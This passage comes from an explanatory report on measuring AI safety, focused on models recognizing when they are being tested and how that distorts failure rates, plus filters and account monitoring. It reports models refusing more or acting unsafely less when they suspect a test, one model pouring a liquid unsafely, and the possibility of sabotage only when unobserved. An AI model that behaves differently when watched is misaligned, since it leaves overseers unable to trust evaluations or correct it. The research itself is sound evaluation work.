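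Outsiders can use the method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two OpenAI models would do better. That is better than chance, but not accurate enough for deciding which model to buy.

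Simulation still cannot reliably detect very rare harms. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Replayed conversations are also poor evidence about determined attackers, who would change their next message in response to what the new model said.

### Models that recognize a test

Replayed conversations also look real to the model, which is another advantage. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) also found that leading models from several companies distinguish tests from real use much better than chance.

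A model that can recognize a test when asked may not suspect one unprompted, and the evidence is mixed on whether models that do suspect a test behave differently.

Models sometimes behave very differently when they suspect a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused 63.3% of the time when they mentioned that they might be in a test, and 36.3% of the time when they didn't. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and in 39% of those in which it didn't.

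These are correlations, and a blatantly harmful request could make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. *SayDo* found no sign that suspicion systematically changed the outcome. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct behavior might be to refuse, then decided that it was supposed to pour a liquid, and poured it.

Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested provide better evidence of whether that suspicion affects its behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes one that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) used a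 similar technique on open models and found that awareness of a test significantly affected safety, but that the effect differed between models.

Other studies found little effect. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues found in 2025 that only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, but it studied the behavior change in depth in only one model.

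So there is no standard correction for test recognition, and comparisons are distorted most when one model is more suspicious than the other. Suppose two models both fail on 24% of requests when they suspect a test and 39% when they don't, and that suspicion causes the difference. If one suspects a test half the time and the other never does, their measured rates will be 31.5% and 39%. In ordinary use, where neither has reason to suspect a test, both would fail 39% of the time.

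The Alignment Forum post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of training. The later version mentioned being in a test roughly twice as often. If its failure rate also fell, someone could easily conclude that the model had become safer when it was instead treating more prompts as tests.

Counting how often a model mentions tests doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from real conversations, although the two also differed in subject matter. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses showed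 suspicion. They also report that an outside evaluator declined to formally assess one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants at an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The simulated environment was so realistic that the models could barely distinguish ordinary coding tasks in it from real use. But Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still distinguish the sabotage tasks from real use when asked, because the tasks themselves looked suspicious.

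This isn't necessarily a flaw in the test. A model that met the same tasks in real use would presumably be just as suspicious, so its behavior in the test would still be a fair guide. The result is less reassuring if the model misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, which Souly and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

Adding more requests to a test would not rule out that a model behaved safely only because it recognized the test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognizing a test at the start and then behaving perfectly throughout. It will pass at least half the time, so a clean result can at most halve the odds that a model is unsafe, whether the test has 520 requests or five million. Kaur makes the more general point that if one decision by the model governs all its responses, those responses are not independent evidence.

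### The model and the system around it

Most people use a language model as part of a larger system, often with filters and account monitoring. A failure rate measured on the model alone can greatly overstate how often that system fails, and a rate measured on the system can greatly understate how often a downloaded copy fails without those protections.

Suppose model A fails on 6% of requests and model B on 16%, but B's developer adds a filter that blocks 90% of B's harmful responses. B's failure rate falls to 1.6%, so the filtered system is safer than unfiltered A. A company that downloads B and runs it itself doesn't get the filter, so its rate is still 16%. The 1.6% may also underestimate the failure rate against a determined attacker, who will look for requests that get past both the model and the filter.

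To find out how much a filter contributes, testers have to change only the filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 through its developer's own service, with a filter and with reasoning turned on, and through another company's service, with no filter and with reasoning turned off. A difference in failure rates between the two setups could come from the filter, the reasoning or both.

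Monitoring makes little difference to a test with one attempt per request, but it can matter a great deal when an attacker needs many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the company has a 10% chance of closing the account after each failed attempt. Without monitoring, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds 87% of the time. With monitoring, the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before the account closes. But an attacker who can open ten accounts, one after another, has an 84% chance, so the protection depends mostly on how hard it is to open a new account.
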